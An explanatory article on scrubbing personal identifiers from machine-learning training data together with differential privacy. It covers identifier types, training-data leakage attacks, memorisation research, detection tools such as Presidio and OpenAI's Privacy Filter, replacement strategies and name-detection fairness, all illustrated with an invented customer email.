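# Removing personal identifiers from training data alongside differential privacy

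## Personal identifiers in training data and how models leak them

Scrubbing is the automated removal or replacement of names, phone numbers and other identifying details in a dataset. Organisations that train machine-learning models on emails, medical notes or customer records often scrub them first, because a trained model can reproduce parts of its training data. Scrubbing takes few resources and catches many identifiers, but it misses some, and nobody can prove how many. Differential privacy (DP) instead sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the probabilities of what training produces, usually by adding noise during training. This guarantee is weaker for facts that appear in many people's records.

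This is the case for using both scrubbing and differential privacy (DP). *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data with DP, lists scrubbing under "Best-Effort PII Removal" and calls it insufficient on its own. PII stands for personally identifiable information, and what counts as PII is less obvious than it seems.

### What counts as an identifier

Take an invented email to the support desk of an online shop:

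> Hello, this is Joan Pettifer, order 48213. The Hartley blood-pressure monitor I bought on 3 March never came. Please ring me on 07700 900142, or try my brother Neil on 07700 900388. My email is joan.pettifer@example.com. I'm the only pharmacist in Aldersby so I can't get away to collect it, and my cardiologist wants readings before my operation.

The shop also keeps a row about her in its customer table:

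| Customer no. | Name | Birth date | Sex | Postcode | Occupation | Last purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20417 | Joan Pettifer | 14 Feb 1971 | F | QX4 7LD | Pharmacist | Blood-pressure monitor |

Personally identifiable information (PII) is information that identifies a person, alone or combined with other information. A direct identifier, such as a full name, phone number or email address, identifies someone on its own. An order number is also a direct identifier for anyone who can search the shop's database. A quasi-identifier, such as a birth date or postcode, identifies someone only in combination with other information. Many people share any given birth date or postcode, but very few share both. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) cite estimates that gender, birth date and postcode together re-identify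 between 63% and 87% of the US population.

European law uses a wider concept, personal data, which covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Joan's purchase of a monitor is personal data because it relates to her, even though it doesn't identify anyone by itself. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) discusses this test in connection with a judgment by the EU's Court of Justice on 4 September 2025. The EU's Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the details needed to tell who wrote them. The court held that the opinions were personal data about their writers and, as eucrim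 summarises the ruling, that coded data can remain personal for the Board even if Deloitte cannot identify anyone. The same data may not be personal for the recipient. By the same logic, a shop that scrubs its emails and keeps the originals probably still holds personal data in the scrubbed copy, while an outside laboratory that receives only that copy might not.

The EU has been considering changes to the definition. EU governments agreed their position on a package of amendments on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They chose to keep the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

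Text can be sensitive without containing any identifiers. The remark about the cardiologist names nobody, but it is probably the part of the email that Joan would least like strangers to read. A scrubber could remove every identifier and still leave the remark in. Conversely, her name on a public register of pharmacists is PII but isn't secret. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that some secrets have a fixed format, like a credit card number, while others appear in ordinary prose, like a man's messages to a support line during a mental health crisis. Software can search for a fixed format, but whether passing on the prose would violate anyone's privacy depends on who is telling whom, and the text often doesn't include that information.

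A public figure's name is a direct identifier, but a model that produces it has usually revealed nothing, since the name is already widespread on the public web. When Lukas and colleagues measured leakage, they therefore excluded any identifier that the model could produce before training on the private data. They concede that this undercounts leaks. The measure would miss a private diagnosis of Barack Obama, which would be a serious leak, and it would exclude an ordinary Ohio resident called Jim Carrey because he shares the actor's name.

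A job is normally a quasi-identifier, but "the only pharmacist in Aldersby" functions as a direct identifier, even though each word is harmless on its own, because anyone can look up the pharmacy and find the person. Whether a detail is a direct identifier or a quasi-identifier therefore depends on the surrounding facts. Software that looks for names and numbers will generally miss such a description.

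An email address such as joan.pettifer@example.com is a direct identifier that often contains another, the person's name. Masking the name everywhere else doesn't remove it from the data if the address remains. Anyone who has the name, or any model that has it in its prompt, can also make a decent guess at the address.

### From collection to release

Joan's email lands in the shop's ticketing system, where support staff, database administrators and possibly the firm that hosts the system can read all of it. Engineers then choose which emails to train on, dropping spam and duplicates mostly by program and reading samples to check the results. The scrubber then processes the full text. If the shop rents a scrubber (Google and Microsoft both sell PII detection as a cloud service), another company handles the raw email as well. After scrubbing, the engineers can work from the cleaned copy, but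 the original stays in the ticketing system until somebody deletes it.

During training, a program passes over the cleaned copy, often several times, and adjusts the model's parameters. Whoever runs the program can access both the data and the model. The shop would apply DP at this stage. Once the model is released, customers or the public can query it. Lukas and colleagues assume that outsiders can reach the model only through an interface that returns the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of one). If the shop publishes the parameters instead, anyone can download them and run as many queries as their hardware allows.

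Scrubbing limits what everyone downstream of it can see, including engineers. Differentially private training limits what people can learn from the model, but not what an engineer can see by opening the training file. Neither restricts who can read the original ticket.

### Memorisation and four attacks

Training a language model raises the probability it assigns to each next token in the training text. Many support emails follow "Please ring me on" with a string of digits, so a model that learns to expect digits there has only learned how people write. But no pattern in English predicts Joan's number, 900142. If the model completes her sentence with it, the model has memorised the number, meaning it has retained specific training content that someone can later extract. Brown and colleagues describe an attack that recovered a real person's full name, address and phone number from the largest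 version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

Repeating an identifier in the training data seems to raise the risk that a model leaks it, but how much is unsettled. Lukas and colleagues studied fine-tuning, which means training a general model further on a smaller private dataset, and found that an identifier occurring twice as often leaked about twice as often. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a model fine-tuned on German hospital records, repetition explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often names leaked.

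Lukas and colleagues define three attacks, all by someone who can query the model but cannot inspect its parameters.

In **extraction**, the attacker has none of the training text and looks for any identifier it contains. They let the model generate thousands of passages from an empty prompt, run a name detector over the output and collect what it finds. Success is measured by the share of the training set's identifiers they collect.

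In **reconstruction**, the attacker holds a scrubbed sentence, say "Please ring me on [PHONE], or try my brother", and wants the missing piece. Write $S_0$ for the text before the gap and $S_1$ for the text after it. The ideal attack would find the string $C$ that maximises

$$\Pr(S_0\,C\,S_1;\theta),$$

the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the completed sentence. Nobody can try every string. The practical version has the model propose candidates (64 in the main experiments), puts each one in the gap, and keeps the one that gives the whole sentence the lowest perplexity, a score that rises as the model finds a text less probable.

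**Inference** uses the same ranking step as reconstruction, but it is much easier because the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right answer. Against one unprotected model, inference from 100 candidates succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 18% for reconstruction.

**Membership inference** is an older attack, in which the attacker already has a complete record and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. The attacker learns no new text, but if the model was trained on a cancer clinic's notes, inclusion amounts to a diagnosis. Lukas and colleagues carried out the attack by training "shadow" models on similar data and comparing the probabilities that the target model and the shadow models assigned to a sentence. They also related it to PII inference, one of their own attacks, which involves telling apart two sentences that differ in a single identifier.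 In membership inference, the two sentences can differ in every word. Anyone who can do PII inference can therefore do membership inference on sentences that contain PII, but a membership attack has to be unusually precise to reveal which phone number was Joan's.

### Recall, precision and F1

Scrubbers and attackers both try to find identifiers, so the same measures apply to both. Joan's email contains six identifiers that a scrubber should remove: two names, two phone numbers, an email address and an order number. Suppose a detector flags five items: Joan's name, both phone numbers, the email address, and "Hartley", a monitor brand that it wrongly labels as a surname. It misses Neil's name and the order number.

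Recall is the share of real identifiers that the detector found, here 4 out of 6, or 67%. Precision is the share of its detections that were real, 4 out of 5, or 80%. F1 combines them into one figure, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.67}{0.80 + 0.67} \approx 0.73$$

F1 gives missed identifiers and wrongful deletions equal weight. Privacy teams seldom want this, because missing Neil's name exposes him, whereas deleting "Hartley" only makes the email slightly less useful.

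In an extraction attack, recall is the share of the training set's identifiers that the attacker obtains, and precision is the share of the identifiers obtained that are in the training set. An attacker with 1,000 phone numbers and 1% precision has about ten from the training set and no easy way to tell which ones they are.

### How much of the leakage is memorisation?

A model can produce a correct identifier without having memorized it. Someone given only the name Joan Pettifer might guess joan.pettifer@gmail.com, and such guesses are sometimes right. Luo, Chen and colleagues argued in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (January 2026) that most reported leakage of PII is guesswork of this kind.

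They tested three models from the mGPT family, with 560 million to 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages. The models' training corpus, mC4, is public, so the researchers could check which names, email addresses and phone numbers it contained. For each attempt they computed an overlap cue, which is the length of the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the target, divided by the length of the target. For email addresses, they dropped endings like ".com", scored the part before the @ and the domain separately, and averaged the two scores, weighted by length. With the prompt "The email of Joan Pettifer is", her address at example.com scores about 0.68. The same address at Gmail would score 0.94, because "gmail" shares four letters with "email" in the prompt.

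Luo and colleagues found that models complete identifiers correctly mostly when the prompt already reveals much of the answer. Given the 100 tokens that preceded each identifier in training, the largest model correctly completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The average cue score, which measures how much the prompt reveals of the identifier, was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the correctly completed phone numbers differed by only one or two digits from a fax number or extension in the prompt. Below a cue score of 0.5, there were almost no correct completions in any language. Eight membership inference methods, which try to detect whether a text was in the training data, did little better than chance.

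The overlap figures alone don't rule out memorisation, since a model may have memorised an address that it could also have guessed. A more telling test used 16,826 examples from outside the training data. At the same level of cue, the largest model got unseen addresses right about as often as those it had trained on, which makes memorisation unlikely to be the main explanation. However, the appendix lists a few hits with little or no overlap, including a Belarusian email address with a cue of 0.00 and an English phone number at 0.20. When Luo and colleagues asked the largest model to list phone numbers, they also counted 2,074 real ones in its output. The true positive rate was only 0.28%, so an attacker would struggle to pick out the real numbers, though that may not reassure the people they belong to.

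The criticism applies only partly to Lukas and colleagues, who removed the most obvious guesses by discarding whatever the model could produce before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning can also teach a general pattern, such as that everyone at a firm has an address of the form first.last, and their check would not catch a guess based on that pattern. One of their own results suggests such guessing. A model they trained with DP on emails from the energy company Enron never produced a real phone number, but it did produce real email addresses, which tend to follow their owners' names.

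Luo and colleagues studied only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, which uses general text. The online shop would be fine-tuning, where the evidence for memorisation is better. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) planted invented identifiers that appeared only in the fine-tuning data. In nearly every setting, they recovered these more often from the fine-tuned model than from the original. The results on hospital records are more mixed. Szep and colleagues prompted models with the text before a patient's or doctor's name, plus the name's first letter. A one-billion-parameter model gave the right name 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after, but the correct answers covered only 15 different names each time. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the number of correct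 answers fell from 83 to 48 after fine-tuning.

Joan's phone number, 07700 900142, can't be guessed from her name, so a model that links the two almost certainly learned the number from her email. Removing the number before training would have prevented that. But a model could still guess her email address from her name, even if it had never seen the address.

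## How software finds and replaces identifiers in text

A scrubber finds the stretches of text that identify someone, called spans, and then deletes or replaces each one. Finding them is the harder step. A short pattern can match Joan's email address, but "Neil" is just a capitalised word, and a detector needs the surrounding words to tell that it names a person. Most scrubbers therefore combine several kinds of detector.

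### Patterns and check digits

The detector that needs the least computation is a regular expression (regex), a pattern that describes the format of a string. A pattern for email addresses might require some letters or digits, an @, a domain name, a dot and at least two more letters. It would find joan.pettifer@example.com in a fraction of a millisecond. Phone number formats vary by country. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wrote patterns for ten-digit US numbers in *Redacting Personal Data*, and a British shop would need its own to find 07700 900142.

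Short numbers are harder to identify by pattern. Joan's order number, 48213, has five digits, like a US zip code. *Example 6*, a tutorial for Microsoft's scrubbing toolkit Presidio, describes a bare five-digit pattern as very weak. A stricter pattern can include neighbouring text. Yashwant and colleagues' zip code pattern matches five digits only after a two-letter state code, as in "TN 38103", and replaces only the digits. The shop could write a similar pattern for the word "order" followed by five digits, which would catch Joan's number but miss the next customer's "my ref is 48377".

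A card issuer chooses the last digit of a card number so that the whole number passes a test called the Luhn algorithm. As Cisco describes it, you double every second digit, counting from the right, then add up the digits of the doubled numbers and the digits you didn't double. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10. Suppose Joan had also typed 4012 8888 8888 1881, a number that payment companies publish for testing.

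- Digits to double: 4, 1, 8, 8, 8, 8, 1, 8. Doubling gives 8, 2, 16, 16, 16, 16, 2, 16, and their digits add up to 8 + 2 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 2 + 7 = 47.
- Digits left alone: 0 + 2 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 1 = 43.
- Total: 47 + 43 = 90, so the number passes.

Changing any one digit of the example number would make it fail the Luhn check. But one in ten random strings of digits passes, so a 16-digit parcel number can be mistaken for a card. By default, Presidio assigns its maximum confidence to a card number that passes, whatever the surrounding words. The rule in *Credit card number*, from Microsoft's documentation for its compliance products, requires 14 to 19 digits and a Luhn pass but skips reserved test numbers, so it would ignore the example.

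Names have no fixed pattern for software to match. A rule that matched any two capitalised words would also mask job titles, companies and towns. When an organisation already knows who wrote a text, it can search for that person's name instead. The shop can look Joan up in its customer table and search her email for "Joan Pettifer", "Joan" and "Pettifer", ignoring case. This finds Joan's name whenever she spells it correctly, but misses Neil's because the software searches only for hers. Yashwant and colleagues call this a known-entity rule, and trace the use of name lists alongside patterns to Scrub, Latanya Sweeney's 1996 system for medical records.

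### Named entity recognition and language models

Named entity recognition (NER) models label words that name things such as people, places and organisations. Developers train them on sentences that annotators have labelled, and the models learn which surrounding words go with each label. In "try my brother Neil on", the words before the name strongly suggest a person, so a good model can label "Neil" correctly without having seen the name before.

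The surrounding words can also mislead the software. In "the Hartley blood-pressure monitor", "Hartley" doesn't refer to a person. Yashwant and colleagues used spaCy, an open-source language-processing library, and found that it labelled "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. It also extended some names past the end of a line into the address below. They cut every name at the line break and added a stop-list, which cancels any person label on a span containing a listed word. The shop could put "Hartley" on its stop-list to keep the monitor's name in the text, but then the scrubber would also leave in the name of any customer called Hartley.

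Large language models can also find and replace identifiers by following written instructions, or after fine-tuning on labelled examples. Instructions can include a policy that would be hard to write as a pattern, such as "mask relatives but keep brand names". The program still needs the exact position of each identifier, which it can get in more than one way. When OpenAI (2026) used GPT-5 models to label training data for its own scrubber, it tried one prompt format that asked for a structured list with the position of each identifier and another that asked for the text with tags around the identifiers. It ran each format at two levels of reasoning effort.

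The drawback is that large language models are slow. In a workload that Yashwant and colleagues measured, the median call to one took 9.1 seconds, whereas their slowest NER-based scrubber took 0.04 seconds per document. The comparison is rough because the call did a different job from the scrubber.

### How Presidio combines detectors

A hybrid scrubber finds structured identifiers with patterns and names with a model, then reconciles the two sets of results. The open-source tool Presidio is a good example because Microsoft documents each step.

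Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* describes a set of recognisers, some based on patterns and some on named-entity recognition (NER) models. Each one returns a span, a type such as "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Presidio then compares the words near each span with that recogniser's list of context words, and raises the score if any match. It compares dictionary forms, so "ringing" matches "ring". After removing duplicates, it discards every detection whose score falls below a threshold.

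Presidio's default threshold is 0, according to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference*, so it keeps even its weakest matches unless someone changes the setting. Companies that build on Presidio choose their own defaults. NVIDIA uses 0.2 and deepset uses 0.35, so their packages can remove different identifiers from the same email.

The table applies these steps to Joan's email with a threshold of 0.5. The scores are invented. The shop has added a zip code recogniser and made "ring" a context word for phone numbers.

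| Detected text | Type | Score | Does Presidio replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan Pettifer | Person | 0.85 | Yes |
| 48213 | US zip code | 0.05 | No, below the threshold |
| Hartley | Person | 0.85 | Yes, wrongly |
| 07700 900142 | Phone number | 0.40, then 0.75 | Yes, because "ring" is nearby |
| Neil | Person | 0.85 | Yes |
| 07700 900388 | Phone number | 0.40 | No, below the threshold |
| joan.pettifer@example.com | Email address | 1.00 | Yes |
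| example.com | Web address | 0.50 | Only as part of the email address |

Neil's number stays in because no context word is close enough to raise its score. A threshold of 0.3 would remove it, but a threshold of 0 would also remove the order number and mislabel it. A lower threshold finds at least as many identifiers, but in a large collection of emails it also deletes more harmless numbers.

The last two rows overlap, and Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* explains how the software handles this. When one span lies inside another, Presidio uses the longer one even if its score is lower, so it replaces the whole email address. When two types cover exactly the same text, it uses the one with the higher score, or chooses arbitrarily if the scores are tied. When two spans overlap only in part, it replaces both and puts the results side by side. In Microsoft's example, "I'm George Washington Square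 Park" becomes "I'm `<PERSON><LOCATION>`" if one recogniser finds the president and another finds the park.

According to the source code reproduced in Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer API Reference*, Presidio merges overlapping spans of the same type, as well as neighbouring ones with only spaces between them. If a model labels "Joan" and "Pettifer" separately, the output contains a single placeholder. An optional setting trims the lower-scoring of two partly overlapping spans, but the default rules favour removing too much text over too little. A wrong label does little harm in masking, but it matters more if the scrubber uses the label to choose a replacement, since a phone number could then turn into a zip code.

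### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free detector that can run on a laptop. OpenAI first trained a small language model to predict the next token, as it had done for gpt-oss, its larger open-weight models. It then turned the model into a labeller by replacing the final layer, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, with one that gives a probability for each of 33 labels.

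OpenAI also changed the model to use the text after each token as well as the text before it. A model that predicts the next token can use only earlier text, but later text also helps a labeller. In "07700 900142 is my number", for example, the words that identify the number come after it. Each layer of Privacy Filter can use the 128 tokens on either side of the token it is processing. OpenAI then trained the converted model on a mix of public and synthetic labelled text.

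Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters but uses 50 million for each token. Each layer contains 128 alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through four of them. The model accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once and labels them all in a single pass, so a long document doesn't have to be split.

The model has eight layers. If each passes information along by at most 128 tokens, a clue can travel at most 1,024 tokens in either direction, so the model can't use all 128,000 tokens to judge each word. OpenAI tested it on messages that introduce a code word for an account number ("marigold", in one example) and give the number much later. Recall fell as the distance between the code word and the number grew. OpenAI thinks the training data contained too few examples of this kind, but more examples wouldn't help at distances beyond about 1,000 tokens.

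The eight categories are private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The filter is meant to leave public information alone, but the line between public and private is fuzzy in practice. In a sample business email in OpenAI's announcement, the filter masks a product launch date as a private date. In Joan's email, the categories cover both names, both phone numbers, the email address and probably the order number. They don't cover occupations, so "the only pharmacist" would stay, although the filter might mask "Aldersby" as an address.

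Each category has four labels, for the beginning, inside and end of a span and for a span of a single token. With one more label for ordinary text ("outside"), that makes 33. Choosing the most probable label for each token separately can produce nonsense. Treat "Joan", "Pettifer" and the comma after them as one token each, and suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| Token | Begin | Inside | End | Single | Outside |
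|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Pettifer | 0 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.15 |
| , | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |

Choosing the highest-scoring label for each token separately gives begin, inside, outside, which is invalid because the name never ends. Privacy Filter instead uses the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for finding the highest-scoring complete sequence, and considers only valid sequences. The sequence begin, end, outside scores 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.99 = 0.36. The sequence single, outside, outside, which would mask only "Joan", scores 0.06 × 0.15 × 0.99 = 0.01. The filter therefore chooses the first sequence and masks the full name.

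The real decoder also adds a bonus or penalty for each kind of step, such as starting a span, continuing it or staying in ordinary text. These settings control the trade-off between recall and precision. If the shop raises the score for starting a span and lowers the score for staying in ordinary text, the filter masks more text and misses fewer identifiers.

OpenAI reports the following results, counting token by token:

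| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 94.04% | 98.04% | 96.00% |
| PII-Masking-300k, corrected | 96.79% | 98.08% | 97.43% |
| CredData (passwords and keys in code) | 74.7% | 96.5% | 84.2% |
| SPY, before fine-tuning | 41.4% | 79.5% | 54.5% |
| SPY, after fine-tuning on 10% of its training data | 96.3% | 96.0% | 96.2% |

PII-Masking-300k is a large synthetic benchmark in several languages. OpenAI found that many of the filter's "false" detections on it were real identifiers that had not been labelled. GPT-5.4 reviewed the disputed detections and judged about 10,000 of them to be correct. Human reviewers checked 100 of these and agreed with every one. OpenAI also reviewed labelled identifiers that the filter had missed, but humans agreed with GPT-5.4 only 85% of the time, so OpenAI did not change those labels. The correction could therefore remove false alarms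 but not misses, which explains why precision rose by nearly three points while recall barely moved. Counting whole identifiers instead of tokens lowers the corrected F1 to 94.2%.

The jump from 54% to 96% F1 also needs careful interpretation. SPY is a synthetic set of legal questions and medical consultations that labels only information about the person asking. If Joan's email were scored this way, masking Neil's name would count as an error. SPY also contains unusual account numbers, which lowered recall. Part of what the filter learned from fine-tuning was therefore a narrower definition of PII, which the shop shouldn't want. Still, the result shows that a team can train the filter on its own definition with little data, since training on just 1% of the SPY training data brought F1 to 88%.

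OpenAI's harder tests show more clearly where the filter fails. The filter found 92% of phone numbers when a clue such as "This is my home landline number" came before the number, 57% when the clue came after it, and 32% when there was no clue. Clues made much less difference for names, with 99%, 96% and 89% found in the same three conditions. The filter did poorly on private addresses in all three, finding 41% even when the clue came first.

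The filter's recall ranged from 94% for Dutch to 97% for French across six western European languages in PII-Masking-300k. On a separate synthetic set in 13 other languages, it ranged from 80% for Hausa to 93% for Portuguese. Some odd formatting lowered recall further. The filter missed about a third of identifiers with digits written as words ("two six eight") and 37% of those with extra spaces between characters. It found 98% of identifiers in which words replaced "@" and ".", but its precision fell to 56%. Customers write like this, sometimes to hide an address from spammers.

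### Comparing the designs

Yashwant and colleagues compared four scrubbers on 100 synthetic CVs. All four used the known-entity rule. The first added only regex patterns, and the second added Presidio with spaCy. The third used Presidio for names and regex for everything else. The fourth, the "fast hybrid", used spaCy's named-entity recognition component without Presidio.

| Design | PII caught | Median time per CV | Loading time |
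|---|---|---|---|
| Regex | 88.9% | 0.20 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 37.59 ms | 5,021 ms |
| Presidio and regex | 100% | 30.23 ms | 1,417 ms |
| Fast hybrid | 100% | 13.48 ms | 1,699 ms |

The regex score follows almost directly from the design of the test. Each CV contained nine identifiers that counted towards the score, including the name of a referee, which no pattern could find. Regex missed all 100 referees and caught everything else, so it scored 8 out of 9, or 88.9%. Without the known-entity rule, it would also have missed the applicants' first names and surnames and scored 6 out of 9, or 67%. Regex would also score lower on emails that mention more relatives and colleagues.

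The three perfect scores are weak evidence of how well the designs would work on real text. The CVs averaged 523 characters and shared one layout. The generator chose from ten first names, ten surnames and five referees, so the NER model had very few different names to detect. The stop-list was written for these CVs. Yashwant and colleagues acknowledge this and expect all the designs to miss identifiers in messier documents.

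In another benchmark, Presidio's recall was 65%. Groot and Coristine (2026), in *Introducing Rampart*, tested it on 30,000 examples in seven languages. Rampart, the competing tool they were presenting, scored 98.4% and Privacy Filter 97.4%, but Rampart had been trained on other examples from the same dataset. The Presidio they tested was only about 13 MB, which suggests it used a small model for finding names, whereas Yashwant and colleagues used spaCy's large model and added patterns for street addresses, zip codes and birth dates. Presidio's recall evidently depends heavily on the set-up and the text.

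The timings are more useful, even though they come from one workstation. At those speeds, scrubbing a million emails of similar length would take about three minutes with regex, under four hours with the fast hybrid and ten and a half hours with Presidio on a single processor core. All of these are small compared with the time and cost of training a large model.

Rampart, from the US government's National Design Studio, removes identifiers from a chatbot message before the user sends it. It combines patterns with a small language model in a 14.7 MB package that runs in a web browser. Google Cloud's Sensitive Data Protection and Azure's PII detection are rented services whose methods aren't necessarily public. Customers can adapt Azure's service by supplying their own synonyms for context words, as Microsoft's *Adapt Personally Identifying Information (PII) to your domain* explains.

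### What goes in the identifier's place

Once the scrubber has found an identifier, the shop has to choose what to do with it. Here are four options for one sentence of Joan's email:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | Please ring me on 07700 900142, or try my brother Neil on 07700 900388. |
| Deletion | Please ring me on , or try my brother on . |
| Masking | Please ring me on [PHONE], or try my brother [NAME] on [PHONE]. |
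| Consistent pseudonyms | Please ring me on [PHONE_1], or try my brother [NAME_2] on [PHONE_2]. |
| Surrogate replacement | Please ring me on 07700 900671, or try my brother Martin on 07700 900215. |

Deleting identifiers leaves broken sentences, which a model trained on the text learns to imitate. Masking them with placeholders such as "[NAME]" keeps the grammar and shows what kind of identifier is missing, but the model may learn to write the placeholders in messages to customers. *How to DP-fy Your Data* warns that placeholders can make the resulting synthetic data less useful and recommends random but realistic replacements instead.

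Consistent pseudonyms give the same value the same label each time it appears, so a model can tell that two sentences are about one person. This can fail when a name appears in different forms. The scheme that Yashwant and colleagues used labels each distinct string, so "Joan Pettifer" and a later "Joan" would get different numbers. Some organisations instead use a hash, a scrambled code that a program computes from the original value. Hashing a phone number protects it poorly unless the program mixes in a secret value, because an attacker can hash every possible number and look for a match. Microsoft points out that an organisation can also turn labels back into names if it keeps a table linking the two.

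Replacing identifiers with surrogates produces the most natural training text. Joshi and Smith (2025), in *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, tested a partial version on 10,000 Enron emails, in which the most common address appeared 879 times. They kept the first occurrence of each address and changed every later one, turning kay.mann@enron.com into something like bob.mann@yahoo.org. Given 16,000 ordinary web prompts, a model fine-tuned on the changed emails produced about 80% fewer real addresses than one fine-tuned on the originals. Its perplexity rose by 5.7%, compared with 23.9% when they removed headers with repeated addresses instead. The training data still contained every real address once. A shop trying to protect Joan would also replace the first occurrence, which Joshi and Smith didn't test.

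Surrogates also help conceal the identifiers that a scrubber misses. Researchers working with clinical notes call this "hiding in plain sight". Suppose the shop's emails contain 1,000 names and the scrubber finds 950, so its recall is 95% whether it masks those names or replaces them. If it masks them, the only names left are the 50 it missed, and anyone can pick them out. If it replaces them with invented names, a reader sees 1,000 names and has only a 5% chance of picking a real one at random.

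Surrogates hide the real names left in the text only if they look like the names they replace. An attacker who obtains the scrubber's list of invented names can assume that any name not on it is real. Surrogates also do not protect Joan from someone who already suspects that she is in the data and searches for "Pettifer". A model can still memorise the 50 real names, and the surrogates only make them harder to recognise in its output. There is also a small risk that an invented name belongs to a real person, who then appears to be awaiting an operation.

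Consistency creates a different problem if it extends across the whole dataset. Suppose Joan has written to the shop 12 times and is [NAME_4417] in every email. One email mentions that she is a pharmacist, another names her town, and a third describes her operation. An attacker can collect everything under that label and work with the combined description. A single missed identifier then exposes all 12 emails. If the scrubber has a 2% chance of leaving one in any given email, and the misses are independent, the chance that it leaves at least one in 12 is

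$$1 - 0.98^{12} \approx 0.22.$$

Consistent surrogates have the same weakness, because using "Ruth Calder" for a customer in every email links that customer's emails just as well as a number does. The shop can limit this linking by choosing new labels for each email, or for each conversation if the model needs to follow one. The model then can't learn how a customer's problems develop over several months, which for some uses is the reason for training on the emails.

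## What scrubbing misses and what it damages

OpenAI reports recall of 98.04% for Privacy Filter on its main benchmark. At that rate, a scrubber that processes a million identifiers leaves about 19,600 in the text. Suppose 100,000 emails contain ten identifiers each. If every miss is an independent accident, the chance that any one email comes out fully clean is

$$0.9804^{10} \approx 0.82,$$

so about 18,000 emails still contain at least one identifier. The true number could be higher, because OpenAI's figure counts tokens. A filter that masks "Joan" and leaves "Pettifer" gets half the credit for a name it has not really hidden.

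### Why misses cluster

Misses are correlated. A detector that fails to recognise a name in one email will often miss it in the next, because the name and the software are the same and the surrounding words are usually similar. Similarly, the shop's pattern for order numbers fails on every customer who writes "my ref is".

Clustered misses leave the expected total at 19,600 but change who is exposed. When the detector missed 2% of names independently, Joan had a 22% chance of being named in at least one of her 12 emails. If it instead always recognises 98% of customers' names and never recognises the other 2%, her risk falls to 2%. But if her name is one it misses, all 12 emails name her, and the model is trained on her name 12 times. Research hasn't settled whether that makes a leak much more likely. Lukas and colleagues found that leakage rose in step with repetition, while Furukawa and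 Oprea found no consistent trend for details that occurred fewer than ten times.

Running the same scrubber twice therefore catches very little that it missed before. A different scrubber with the same recall would cut the 19,600 leftovers to about 380 if its misses were unrelated to the first one's. But two models trained on similar names will tend to miss the same ones. The clustering of misses also weakens surrogate replacement. If the scrubber misses mainly unusual names and replaces the names it catches with common ones, a reader can guess that the unusual names are real.

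Recall also varies with the kind of identifier. Lukas and colleagues cite earlier work on clinical text in which a detector found 97% of names but only 80% of care unit numbers. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an evaluation of the filter on 32 datasets in 14 languages, found that it did best on identifiers with a regular format. Email addresses came first, followed by phone numbers, account numbers, street addresses and, last, people's names. Names probably did poorly partly because some general datasets label every person mentioned, whereas OpenAI trained the filter not to flag public figures.

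### Whose names get missed

Privacy Filter's recall on OpenAI's own tests was lower for Hausa than for French, and OpenAI warns that the filter may miss uncommon names, initials and regional naming conventions. Differences like these exist within English too. *In the Name of Fairness* (2023), by Xiao, Pollard and colleagues, tested nine tools on names in hospital discharge notes. The researchers took 100 real notes and filled the places where names went with names from 16 sets, which differed by gender, race, popularity and the decade when the names were popular. This produced 16,000 notes with 116,160 mentions of names. Because only the names changed, a difference in recall between two sets comes from the names.

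The race gap in the table is the average distance, in percentage points, between each racial group's recall and the recall for all four groups together.

| Tool | Recall | Precision | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 97.4% | 92.0% | 0.6 |
| Microsoft | 96.0% | 66.4% | 2.3 |
| NeuroNER | 94.4% | 94.6% | 4.5 |
| Amazon | 92.5% | 92.3% | 2.2 |
| Stanza | 88.1% | 67.8% | 1.6 |
| Google | 86.9% | 60.9% | 2.5 |
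| Philter | 79.4% | 22.7% | 0.0 |
| MIST | 75.1% | 47.4% | 2.2 |
| spaCy | 62.9% | 91.7% | 1.3 |

The average gap in recall can look small even when a tool does much worse on one group's names. If three groups had equal recall and the fourth lagged, NeuroNER's average gap of 4.5 points would mean that the fourth was 12 points behind. NeuroNER did especially badly on names associated with Asian Americans. Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's tools all found White and Hispanic names more reliably than Black and Asian ones. Average recall across the nine tools was higher for very rare White names than for moderately common Asian ones, so rarity alone doesn't explain the difference.

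Philter, which is rule-based, treated all groups alike, but it masked so much text that fewer than one in four of its detections were names. It still missed a fifth of the real names.

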